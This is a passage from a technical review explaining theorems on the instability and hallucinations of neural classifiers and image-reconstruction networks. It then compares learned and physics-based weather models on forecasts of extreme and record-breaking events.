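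1. There are infinitely many classification problems, though by no means all, with the following property.
2. For each of these problems and any bound ε, however small, there are suitable distributions of examples.
3. For each such distribution, choose any number of layers and any number of neurons in each.
4. Then choose any number of examples above a threshold that depends on the choice in step 3.
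5. With high probability, some network of the chosen size labels all the training and test examples correctly. But for every network of that size, there is a single change smaller than ε that makes it wrong on several of them.

Step 5 covers every possible setting of the weights, so no training method, including adversarial training, can help. The theorem is therefore about what networks of a given size can represent. The stable network in the claim comes after all five steps. Its size depends on the data, and it is outside the set of networks available to the training procedure. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, training could in principle have reached the robust network.

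"Fixed architecture" thus excludes enlarging the network as the data grow. It doesn't exclude looking at the data and then choosing a network that is big enough. For at least one wrong answer, the threshold in step 4 is at least a constant times

[(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ⋯ ]^(3/2),

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. Leaving out the constant, whose value the theorem doesn't specify, this is a million examples for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For three hidden layers of 1,000, it is about 32 trillion. ImageNet has about 14 million pictures. The theorem may never apply to a network of practical size trained on a realistic amount of data.

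The problems in the proof resemble the one Thesing and colleagues used in their experiment. The correct label is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, where x₁ is the first input and a is a fixed number. The label alternates faster and faster as x₁ approaches zero, which is where the examples lie. As in that experiment, the second input is a tiny clue that reveals the label, so even a small network can classify every example correctly. Once an attacker removes the clue, what remains is a long row of points with alternating labels. The output of a ReLU network of fixed size can have only a limited number of kinks along a line, so the network must misclassify some of these points.

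The stable network withstands only changes below a limit, and that limit shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. Bastounis and colleagues argue that real networks also rely on useful but unstable clues, citing experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. Those experiments show that such clues exist in photographs, but not that photographs share the endless alternation that makes a fixed network size inadequate.

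A second theorem in the same paper shows that for any training algorithm, even a randomized one, there are training sets for which a network with minimal loss exists but the algorithm cannot reliably compute that network's outputs. The probability of failure can be arbitrarily close to one half. The algorithm can read the training examples to any precision, but never exactly. The order matters again, because the difficult training sets are chosen after the algorithm.

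### Robustness can need more examples

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a learner may need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* summarises the gap as a factor of order √d for a mixture of Gaussian classes, when the attacker can change every input by a limited amount.

A simple version of their setting has 10,000 inputs and two classes. The average member of class A is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average member of class B is the same pattern with the signs flipped. Each example is its class average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 4 on every input. The learner doesn't know the pattern, so it averages its training examples, after flipping the signs of those from class B, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. An attacker may change each input by 0.5, a quarter of the difference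 between the class averages. The table gives approximate scores for new members of class A.

| Weights from | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 example | 10,000 | 1,650 | −6,500 |
| 16 examples | 10,000 | 570 | 4,200 |
| The true pattern | 10,000 | 400 | 5,000 |

A single training example is enough for almost perfect accuracy, since the average score is six standard deviations above zero, but an attacker can still flip nearly every label. The noise in that example causes an error in each of the 10,000 weights. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up, as in the linear argument. With 16 examples, the errors are a quarter of the size and the attack fails.

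Schmidt and colleagues' result covers every learning method, not just averaging, so a better algorithm can't remove the gap for this kind of data. Photographs are not noisy copies of two fixed patterns, so the theorem doesn't give the number of extra examples a classifier of photographs would need.

### Errors close to every input

Other theorems leave out training entirely. Bastounis and colleagues cite several, among them one by Shafahi and colleagues, that limit the stability of any classifier in terms of the number of dimensions. The basic argument follows from isoperimetry. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input it gets wrong. The Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1, so g must be almost constant over nearly all of the data. It is also zero 1% of the time, so its average can't be far from zero. Putting these facts into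 the definition of isoperimetry gives

average distance to an error ≤ √(2c · ln(2/0.01) / d).

For c = 1 and d = 150,528, this is 0.008, or 0.8% of the length of a typical picture. Greater accuracy hardly helps, because even if a classifier is wrong on only one input in a million, the average distance from an input to an error is still at most 1.4% of that length. The argument applies equally to a neural network, a set of hand-written rules and a person.

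The usual reply is that natural images don't satisfy the assumption. If photographs of cats and photographs of lorries form two well-separated groups, then the distance to the nearest lorry photograph is zero for the lorries and large for the cats. This distance function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 but is far from constant. Isoperimetry could still hold within each group, but the relevant dimension may be small. One of the estimates that Bubeck and Sellke cite gives ImageNet an effective dimension d of about 40. The bound is then 0.51, half the length of the picture, which is too large to establish anything about changes that people can't see.

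A low effective dimension limits what the theorem can prove about realistic pictures, but it doesn't show that a classifier is safe, because an attacker can produce pictures that no camera would.

### Where the missing problem model matters

The argument about nearby errors doesn't depend on whether the classifier has a problem model. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish results of this kind from their own because they want to explain why networks fail where a person or another network can be both accurate and stable. The linear argument also doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so a scoring rule with 150,528 weights chosen by experts would be as vulnerable as a learned one.

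Bubeck and Sellke's law indirectly distinguishes between the two kinds of system. If someone writes down a rule before seeing the training labels, it won't reproduce the noise in them, so the law sets no limit on how smooth the rule can be. But a learned model can also avoid this limit if training stops early or the model is very large. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Their construction stores every example and assigns its label to the surrounding region, with the value fading to zero at a distance of 1. It is stable, but it is only a table of examples, with no account of the problem.

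In the settings of Vardi and Frei and their colleagues, one could build a robust network from the positions and labels of the examples or clusters, which the data contain. But nothing in ordinary training favors that network. Adversarial training supplies the missing knowledge that small changes to an input don't alter the correct label.

Knowledge of the problem helps more directly in the other two cases. Someone who knows the true pattern in the Gaussian example can build a robust classifier without any training examples. In the construction of Bastounis and colleagues, a one-line program that divides, rounds up and checks whether the result is odd works at every scale, while a ReLU network has to keep growing.

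Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, describe a problem where knowledge makes an even bigger difference, but to learning rather than stability. Each picture is labelled by whether the number of black squares in some hidden part of it is even or odd. Someone who knows this much, but not which squares count, can find them by solving linear equations, using only slightly more examples than there are squares. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient training fails if it starts from random weights and its steps contain a tiny amount of noise. In a related experiment, the label depended on all the squares in a 13 × 13 grid, and a network trained on 1,000 pictures learned the training set but did no better than guessing on new pictures. A program that uses the correct rule gets every picture right, but its answer flips whenever a single counted square changes colour, because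 the correct answer does too.

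## Theorems on reconstruction from incomplete measurements

Image reconstruction has a simpler source of sensitivity than classification, because the measurements may not contain enough information to distinguish two objects. The *null space* of a forward model A, also called its kernel, is the set of changes z with Az = 0. Adding such a change to an object does not affect the measurements. For the scanner that records only two sums from a row of four pixels, the rows (0, 0, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 10, 0) differ by (0, 0, 5, −5), which lies in the null space. An MRI scan that records a quarter of the frequencies of a 256 × 256 image has 16,384 measurements for 65,536 unknowns, so its null space has 49,152 dimensions.

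If two objects differ by a change in the null space, a method gets the same input for both and can't distinguish them. If the difference has a tiny effect on the measurements, a method can tell the objects apart, but only by reacting strongly to that effect.

### The cost of telling two objects apart

Let f be any reconstruction method, and let x and x′ be two objects whose measurements differ by η. Suppose that f recovers each object to within a distance e (here an error in the image, not the measurement noise). Going from x to x′ by way of the two reconstructions can't be shorter than going directly, so

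‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ 2e + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖.

The two outputs therefore differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2e, while the inputs differ only by η. Dividing one by the other gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant L of the method:

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2e) / η.

Suppose a scanner measures only the first pixel of a two-pixel object. The objects x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1.01, 1) give readings of 1 and 1.01, which differ by η = 0.01, while the distance between the objects is just over 1. A method that recovers both to within 0.1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80. An error of 0.01 in the reading can then change the image by 0.8, which is most of the difference between a dark pixel and a bright one.

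Accepting a larger error lowers the limit, to 20 for e = 0.4 and almost zero for e = 0.5. A method that returns (y, 0.5) for every reading y has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its grey second pixel is wrong for both objects. Accuracy and stability therefore conflict for this pair of objects, whether f is a neural network or a hand-written formula, because the derivation assumes nothing about f.

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a local form of this bound. It shows that f is steep close to the measurements of x, and stays steep for all measurements in a small ball around them. This also happens if f recovers x well but returns something very different for a nearby object. The same argument applies without a null space when a large difference between images has a small but nonzero effect on the measurements, as in removing blur from a photograph. *To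 Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues) analyses the trade-off for networks on such problems, with at least as many measurements as unknowns.

### False details with and without instability

The bound also explains one way hallucinations arise. Suppose a method recovers both two-pixel objects to within 0.1, and someone scans x = (1, 0). A measurement error of 0.01 changes the reading to 1.01, the same reading x′ would give. The method then returns an image close to (1.01, 1), with a bright second pixel that the object doesn't have. The opposite error, in a scan of x′, makes a real bright pixel disappear.

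A stable method can hallucinate too. The method that returns (y, 1) for every reading has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and recovers x′ perfectly, but it also adds the bright pixel when reconstructing x. Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version, which they call *detail transfer*. If a detail changes the measurements by at most δ, and f recovers the object with the detail to within δ, then f also adds the detail when reconstructing the object without it. For any noise of size up to δ, the result is within (1 + 2L)δ of the object with the detail.

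To demonstrate it, they trained a U-net on 1,200 brain images and one extra image with a drawing of a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure added. They designed the Mickey Mouse figure to lie in the null space of the scan, which recorded 20% of the frequencies, whereas the thumb clearly affected the measurements. The network reproduced the extra image accurately. When they gave it measurements of the same brain without either drawing, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a second experiment, on simulated CT scans, a network trained on an image containing the word "SIAM" added the word to the clean version of that image. The word affected the measurements, but only slightly.

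The first result was partly certain in advance, because the brain with the thumb alone gives the same measurements as the brain with both drawings. Any method that recovers one must get the other wrong. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a network that reconstructs the wrong image for a particular patient, but the drawings were designed to be nearly or completely invisible to the scanner. How often real tumours or lesions are that hard to see depends on the scanner and the disease.

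Testing a method on more images doesn't eliminate the risk of hallucination. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for any method that is accurate on a finite set of images, there are infinitely many larger classes of images on which it hallucinates with high probability. The finite set can include the test images as well as the training images, so a high test score alone can't rule out that real brain scans form such a class. The proof doesn't show that they do, because it builds these classes around the given method by adding barely visible details to one of the images.

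The same theorem also shows that an algorithm given the class of images can compute networks that don't hallucinate on that class. In the proof, the algorithm uses the exact measurements to identify which image in the class produced them, then outputs a network that returns that image. Knowledge of the possible images is therefore decisive, at least when there is no noise. If the noise were larger than the tiny differences between the images' measurements, the algorithm could no longer identify the right image.

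### Random noise

Antun and colleagues argued that harmful errors need not be rare, and Gottschling and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. The theorem assumes only that f is continuous and that the random noise can take any value. The probability of a failure is then above zero, so Gottschling and colleagues call instabilities and hallucinations "not rare events".

For the two-pixel scanner, the probability that random noise produces a false pixel can be large. Suppose the method draws a fully bright second pixel whenever the reading is 1.01 or more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 16% of scans of x = (1, 0) will contain the false pixel. A real scan has thousands of measurements, so random noise has little effect in any single direction, as with the linear classifier. The probability could therefore be negligible unless the noise is much stronger or there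 are very many harmful directions.

Gottschling and colleagues also prove that some Gaussian noise with a small average triggers the failure with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In the proof, however, this noise is the harmful error plus a little randomness. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how large the random part can be. A further theorem allows less and less randomness as the number of measurements grows, but it holds only if the method behaves similarly over a whole ball of images.

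The experiments include both kinds of noise. Zero-mean Gaussian noise made the Deep MRI network remove a feature from a heart image. Noise whose mean was a worst-case error computed for a different image caused severe artefacts in AUTOMAP's reconstructions. A fixed fault in a scanner could in principle act like the second kind and affect many patients, although these examples don't measure how often that happens.

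### Training on accuracy alone

Training usually minimises the average of ‖f(y) − x‖² over pairs of measurements y and images x. This loss does not penalise a steep f. If the training set contains both two-pixel objects with exact readings, the loss is zero only if f returns (1, 0) for a reading of 1 and (1.01, 1) for a reading of 1.01, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. The stable method that always makes the second pixel grey has a squared error of about 0.25 on each object, so training that minimises the loss produces an unstable method instead.

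Adding noise to the training measurements changes which method has the lowest loss. If the two objects are equally common, the best value for the second pixel is the probability, given the reading, that the object was x′. The table gives the outputs for exact readings after training with noise.

| Standard deviation of training noise | Second pixel for x (true value 0) | Second pixel for x′ (true value 1) | Steepest slope |
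| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | At least 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 1 |

Stronger noise makes the method flatter and less accurate, until it hardly distinguishes the objects. Gottschling and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment modelled on one by Genzel and colleagues. They trained three ItNet networks with identical architectures on 25,000 images of ellipses, one with no noise, one with low noise and one with high noise. The more noise a network was trained with, the less accurate and more stable it was. They then inserted a word into a test image, though no training image contained text. The high-noise network failed to reproduce the word, but the other two reproduced it accurately.

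The right amount of training noise is hard to choose because it depends on which details matter. A small tumour and a harmless speckle may have an equally weak effect on the measurements, and the training noise suppresses both.

Low training error can also conflict with the lowest possible worst-case error. Suppose the two-pixel objects (1, 0) and (1, 1) give identical readings, and the training set contains only the first. A method that learns the first perfectly returns (1, 0) for both, so its error on the second is 1. Returning (1, 0.5) would limit the error to 0.5 on both. Gottschling and colleagues prove that this conflict occurs for many classes of images, even for methods with a low error on the test images. If the second object is very rare, though, most users would rather have the method that returns (1, 0), since it is nearly always right, than accept an error of 0.5 on every image.

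### What a sparse method gives up

For the two-pixel scanner, a method that minimises the sum of the absolute pixel values while matching the reading y always returns (y, 0). It recovers x exactly, misses the bright pixel in x′, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. It is stable because its assumption about images rules out x′ in advance, no matter how many examples of x′ are available.

To avoid giving up details arbitrarily, compressed sensing also requires the scanner to have the *robust null space property*. This property implies that two sparse images can have similar measurements only if the images are similar. The two-pixel scanner lacks it, because (0, 1) is as sparse as (1, 0) but gives the same reading as an empty object.

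A scanner that takes two measurements of three pixels, the first minus the second and the second minus the third, has the property for the class of objects with one non-zero pixel. Its null space contains only rows of three equal values, such as (1, 1, 1), and no two objects in the class differ by such a row. If the object is (5, 0, 0), the readings are 5 and 0, and the rows that fit are (5 + t, t, t) for any t. The sum of the pixel sizes is smallest at t = 0, so the method recovers the object correctly. It makes serious errors only for objects outside the class, such as (5, 5, 0), which has the same readings as (0, 0, −5). The method returns (0, 0, −5) because it is sparser.

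If the robust null space property holds, the error of the sparse method is at most a constant times the size of the part of the image that isn't sparse, plus another constant times the size of the noise. So if an image and a copy with an added detail are both sparse and have nearly the same measurements, the detail must be small. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, sparse methods generally avoid the failures described in their theorems. They add that when sparse methods do fail, the errors tend to look like wavelet patterns, which are easier to recognise than false anatomy.

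These conditions explain how Darestani and colleagues could still find harmful perturbations for sparse regularisation. A scan may have too few measurements for the guarantee to hold, the constants may be large, and real knees are only approximately sparse. Gottschling and colleagues accept that sparse methods can be vulnerable, and mention that the problem in those experiments may itself have been moderately ill-conditioned. Because the assumption is explicit, researchers can state which images the method handles well, but someone still has to check that the scanner and the patients satisfy it.

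### Networks that exist but can't be computed

The theorems so far concern which methods are possible. A suitable method may exist even though no training procedure can find it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, prove this for networks that are meant to solve sparse-regularisation problems. For any collection of such problems, accurate networks exist. But for any whole numbers K > 2 and M, there are classes of well-conditioned problems for which all of the following hold:

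- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 1 digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training data.
- An algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 2 digits from at most M training data.

The proof uses inputs that a computer can read to any precision but never exactly. Such inputs are common in practice. For example, the matrix that describes an MRI scan contains irrational numbers. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem about training algorithms relies on the same kind of input.

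The difficulty appears in the small problem of finding the numbers z₁ and z₂ with the smallest |z₁| + |z₂| that satisfy a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. If a₁ is larger, the answer is close to (1, 0), and if a₂ is larger, it is close to (0, 1). An algorithm that reads both a₁ and a₂ as 1.000000 can't determine which is larger. It can read more digits, but those may agree too, and it has to stop at some point. Whatever it then outputs will be wrong for some inputs that share the digits it has read. It could output (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.7 from both possible answers, but it can't guarantee an error much smaller than that.

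The attainable accuracy thus depends on the distance between the competing answers. If they were only 0.0014 apart, the midpoint would be within 0.0007 of both. Unless there is a tie, a small enough change to a₁ or a₂ barely changes the answer. Such a class can therefore count as well-conditioned even though two inputs that agree to many digits can have very different answers.

Colbrook and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on three classes of problem with different accuracy barriers. The largest errors in the three classes were about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003. In each class, both networks reached the accuracy the theorem allows, but neither was accurate to one more digit.

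The result covers every algorithm, so it applies to conventional software as much as to training. It concerns finding the exact minimiser, which isn't always necessary for a good image. In the tie above, both answers fit the measurement almost equally well. Colbrook and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks, called FIRENETs, under a version of the robust null space property, which some MRI sampling patterns satisfy with high probability. The barrier therefore rules out a general guarantee that training will find a good network wherever one exists, but it doesn't explain why any particular medical network is unstable.

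### The size of unavoidable false details

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study how large a false detail can be and when one must occur. They start from a set of realistic objects and a limit on the noise. For each measurement y, the *feasible set* contains all realistic objects that could have produced y with noise within that limit. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of them. The *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

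If x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1.01, 1) are the only realistic objects and the noise is below 0.01, a reading of 1.005 could come from either, so the feasible set contains both. The worst-case kernel size is just over 1. No method can have a worst-case error below half that size, because a single answer can't be closer than that to both objects.

Most of the results concern methods that return only realistic objects and are *consistent*, meaning that the forward model applied to the output reproduces the measurements to within the noise. Iagaru and colleagues say that a method hallucinates a detail of size s on an object if three things hold for a chosen set of noise values:

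1. The object with the detail added is also realistic.
2. The output is always within s of the object with the detail, and at least s away from the true object.
3. For at least one noise value, the output includes exactly the object with the detail.

They prove that, if s is at most half the size of the detail, this happens if and only if the method is too accurate on the object that really has the detail, meaning that it recovers that object exactly for at least one of the corresponding noise values and to within s for all of them. In the two-pixel example, a method that returns x′ for the reading 1.005 is right if the object was x′ and the noise was −0.005, but it is hallucinating if the object was x and the noise was +0.005. The reading is the same in both cases, so a method that gets the first right must hallucinate in the second. One can check the condition without knowing which object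 was in the scanner, which makes it useful in practice.

A consistent method with realistic outputs can't add a false detail larger than the worst-case kernel size. But if a measurement's feasible set has a diameter D above zero, a consistent method that gives one realistic answer must, for some object in that set, hallucinate a detail of any size s below D/2 in the sense defined above. Iagaru and colleagues call such details small, but they are small only relative to D, which may be large. A method with realistic outputs that hardly change with noise has the same problem, even if it isn't consistent. Iagaru and colleagues therefore warn that training with noise doesn't protect against hallucinations.

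A method can avoid the lower limit by returning an unrealistic compromise, such as a grey pixel where every real pixel is black or white, or by returning several different answers. A diffusion model that produces x in some runs and x′ in others doesn't hallucinate under this definition, which requires every answer to be close to the object with the false detail. A user who looks at only one answer would still be misled half the time if both objects were equally common.

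Iagaru and colleagues estimate D from a collection of realistic images and the forward model, without a trained network. Their first algorithm computes the measurements each image would give, finds which images fit each recorded measurement, and calculates the distances between images that fit the same one. The second takes the largest distance for each measurement. The estimate never exceeds the true diameter, and they prove that it converges to the true value as the collection grows, if the images come from a suitable random sample. With a limited collection, the estimate can be far too low. If only one image in the collection fits a measurement, the estimate for that measurement is zero, even though another patient's anatomy might fit equally well.

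The approach was tested on enlarging low-resolution pictures of handwritten digits, accelerated MRI and sharpening satellite images, and reportedly also works for modern generative models. A large estimate is more informative than a small one because it comes with two realistic images that can't be distinguished using the measurements.

### What the forward model can't correct

The limits on accuracy come from the measurements and the set of possible objects, so they apply to every reconstruction method. Iagaru and colleagues name total variation and diffusion models among these methods. The methods differ in what they do with details that the measurements barely show. Sparse regularisation keeps or removes such details according to a written rule, and its theory describes the images for which this works. A network trained only for accuracy treats them in whatever way lowered its training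 error, so it may reproduce a detail in one patient and invent it in another.

Building in the forward model doesn't change this, because it only allows an image to be checked against what the scanner recorded, and every object in the feasible set passes that check. Gottschling and colleagues say that neither enforcing consistency nor training with several sampling patterns prevents the failures in their theorems. This helps explain why Deep MRI and MRI-VN are unstable.

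Better measurements help. If the two-pixel scanner also recorded the second pixel, the measurements of x and x′ would be as far apart as the objects themselves, and the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant for an error of 0.1 would fall from 80 to 0.8. Knowledge about the objects can also help. If anatomy rules out x′, the feasible set for a reading of 1.005 contains only x, and a method can be both stable and accurate. But if a patient does have x′, the method will return the wrong image, and the error can't be detected from the reading.

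## Weather forecasts from physics and from data

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, while radiologists often don't find out whether a reconstructed image is accurate. Weather services have issued physics-based forecasts for over half a century, and since 2022 learned models have forecast the same quantities for the same days. No other task allows as large a comparison between models written from knowledge of the problem and models fitted to examples.

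### From today's weather to tomorrow's

A *numerical weather model* divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The program uses the equations of air motion to calculate how fast each value is changing, multiplies these rates by a short time step, adds the results to the stored values and repeats the process from the new state. Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second and the air gets 1 °C colder with every 100 km upwind. The temperature at a fixed point then falls by 0.0001 °C per second, or 0.06 °C in a ten-minute step. After 144 steps, or one day, the temperature is 8.6 °C lower if nothing else has changed. Clouds are often smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, which may work less well in extreme conditions.

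A learned model takes one large step instead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give the usual form as

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere, N a neural network and Δt usually 6 to 24 hours. Developers fit N to about 40 years of successive states. For a ten-day forecast with a 24-hour step, the program applies N ten times, each time to its own last output.

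The states used for training are estimates, because stations, aircraft and satellites don't observe every cell. Forecasters produce them through *data assimilation*, which adjusts a short physics-based forecast to fit new measurements without straying too far from the forecast. A *reanalysis* applies a single data assimilation system to decades of old measurements. The usual training set is ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models generally also get their starting states from physics-based systems, so if those systems deteriorated, the learned forecasts would get worse too. The comparison is therefore between a physics-based model and a network trained on such a model's corrected output.

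ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, as an operational public service since February 2025. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models still predict fewer quantities than physics-based models, and at coarser resolution in space and time, but need almost no computing power to produce a forecast.

### Better on average, weaker on intensity

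*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. Learned models outperform physics-based models on most headline scores, which average over the globe and all days. Google's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 targets. GenCast, also from Google, produces an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts meant to cover the plausible outcomes. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

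The review also finds that learned models are mostly better at predicting temperature extremes and tropical cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tend to be better at predicting how intense an event will be. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models matched an American physics-based model on the track but, unlike that model, underestimated the winds near the surface. Results for *atmospheric rivers*, long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, depend on the test. Learned models have smaller errors in moisture transport at individual grid points, but the rivers they predict are too small, too weak and too smooth.

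The scoring method encourages this smoothness. If a model predicts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, the usual squared-error score penalises it twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm was. A blurred storm gets a smaller penalty, so a network trained to minimise squared error learns to blur whatever it can't place exactly. The blurring increases with lead time.

In December 2022, a cold front over the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the learned models missed the extreme sharpness of the temperature drop. Researchers who studied the case speculate that the learned models had learned the typical speed of such fronts from past data.

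Newer learned models have extended their lead in forecasting storm tracks. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three learned ensembles with ECMWF's in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* Google's FGN, one of the three, gave better probabilistic forecasts of location than ECMWF's ensemble for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025. Intensity remained a weakness. Forecasts that combine learned and physics-based models often beat physics-based forecasts alone.

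### Records and the choice of score

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of whether a learned model can go beyond its training examples, since the equations of air motion apply to record temperatures as to any others. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted a record whenever a land grid cell went beyond its previous extreme for that calendar month in 1979–2017, the period that covers the models' training data. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. One heatwave can produce many records because it covers many neighbouring cells and lasts for several readings.

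Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three learned models that each issue a single forecast. Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was better at nearly all lead times, with the largest gap in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling" at the most extreme values in the training data.

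However, a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme enough to be a record. Suppose a city's record is 40 °C, and on each of 100 days the best available information gives a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 36 °C. The average is 37.2 °C. The table compares three single-value forecasts with one that states the probability. "One simulation" picks 42 °C or 36 °C at random with the correct probabilities, as a perfect physical model with a slightly uncertain starting state might. Errors are root-mean-square, and the *Brier score* is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Lower values are better for both.

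| Forecast | Records forecast in 100 days | Error, all days | Error, record days | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average, 37.2 °C | 0 | 2.4 °C | 4.8 °C | 0.20 |
| One simulation | About 20 | 3.4 °C | 5.4 °C | 0.32 |
| Always 42 °C | 100 | 5.4 °C | 0 °C | 0.80 |
| "20% chance of 42 °C" | – | – | – | 0.16 |

Of the three single values, the average has the smallest error over all days, but it never predicts a record. Always predicting 42 °C looks perfect when judged only on days when a record fell. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The probability forecast contains no more information than the average, but it is the only one that gives the probability of a record.

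Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that Zhang and colleagues confuse the type of forecast with its quality by comparing HRES, a single physical simulation, with a learned average. The example supports them on the number of records and on the mild predictions, but not on the size of the errors. On record days, one random simulation has a larger error than the average, so HRES must have had some other advantage. It might have carried more information about records, tended to predict extremes, or been scored against a more favourable reference for the actual weather. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out a tendency to predict extremes by also scoring cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

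### Probabilistic forecasts of records

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles from two learned models, WeatherGen (the operational GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (FGN), with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction, fitted separately at each location to earlier forecasts. The comparison covered temperature forecasts for all land areas in 2022, from 12 hours to 5 days ahead, and again counted records relative to 1979–2017.

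| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per forecast record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

The learned ensembles did better than the physics-based one at every lead time. But the statistical correction removed most of the difference in missed records, so the physics-based ensemble missed them mainly because its members were too similar and too cool near the ground, not because its equations prevented it from reaching record temperatures.

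Because learned forecasts take little compute, forecasters can also run many more of them. For *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) ran 7,424 learned forecasts from each day of that summer. This ensemble missed 0.6% of observed heat extremes, compared with 5.8% for ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. Part of the difference is due to size alone, since all 50 members of even a perfect ensemble would fall below about one in 51 ordinary observations.

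Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles' forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They defined records relative to 1979–2021. The end date matters because they report that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public forecasts for 2022 was trained on data through 2021. Some of the records in Wessel and colleagues' test may therefore have had precedents in that version's training data.

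Their main score looks only at temperatures or wind speeds beyond the old record, but it includes every day. For heat it is

∫ from r to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where r is the old record, F(z) the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x the value that occurred, and 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. In the city example, the forecast of a 20% chance of 42 °C scores 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 on a record day and 0.2² × 2 = 0.08 on an ordinary day. A forecast that rules out a record scores 2 and 0. The score thus penalises both missed records and false alarms.

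In forecasts two days ahead, all four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record boundary, by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the learned ensembles were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based one, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

The learned models' advantage for heat grew to between 55 and 62% when temperatures went far beyond the old record. This is limited evidence that they can extrapolate, because only 28 such cases occurred and many may have belonged to the same heatwaves. Most of the gain came from giving lower probabilities to extremes that did not happen. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones by a related score. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extremes about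 eight times too often, whereas in Wessel and colleagues' test it predicted ordinary records too rarely.

### Two versions of what happened

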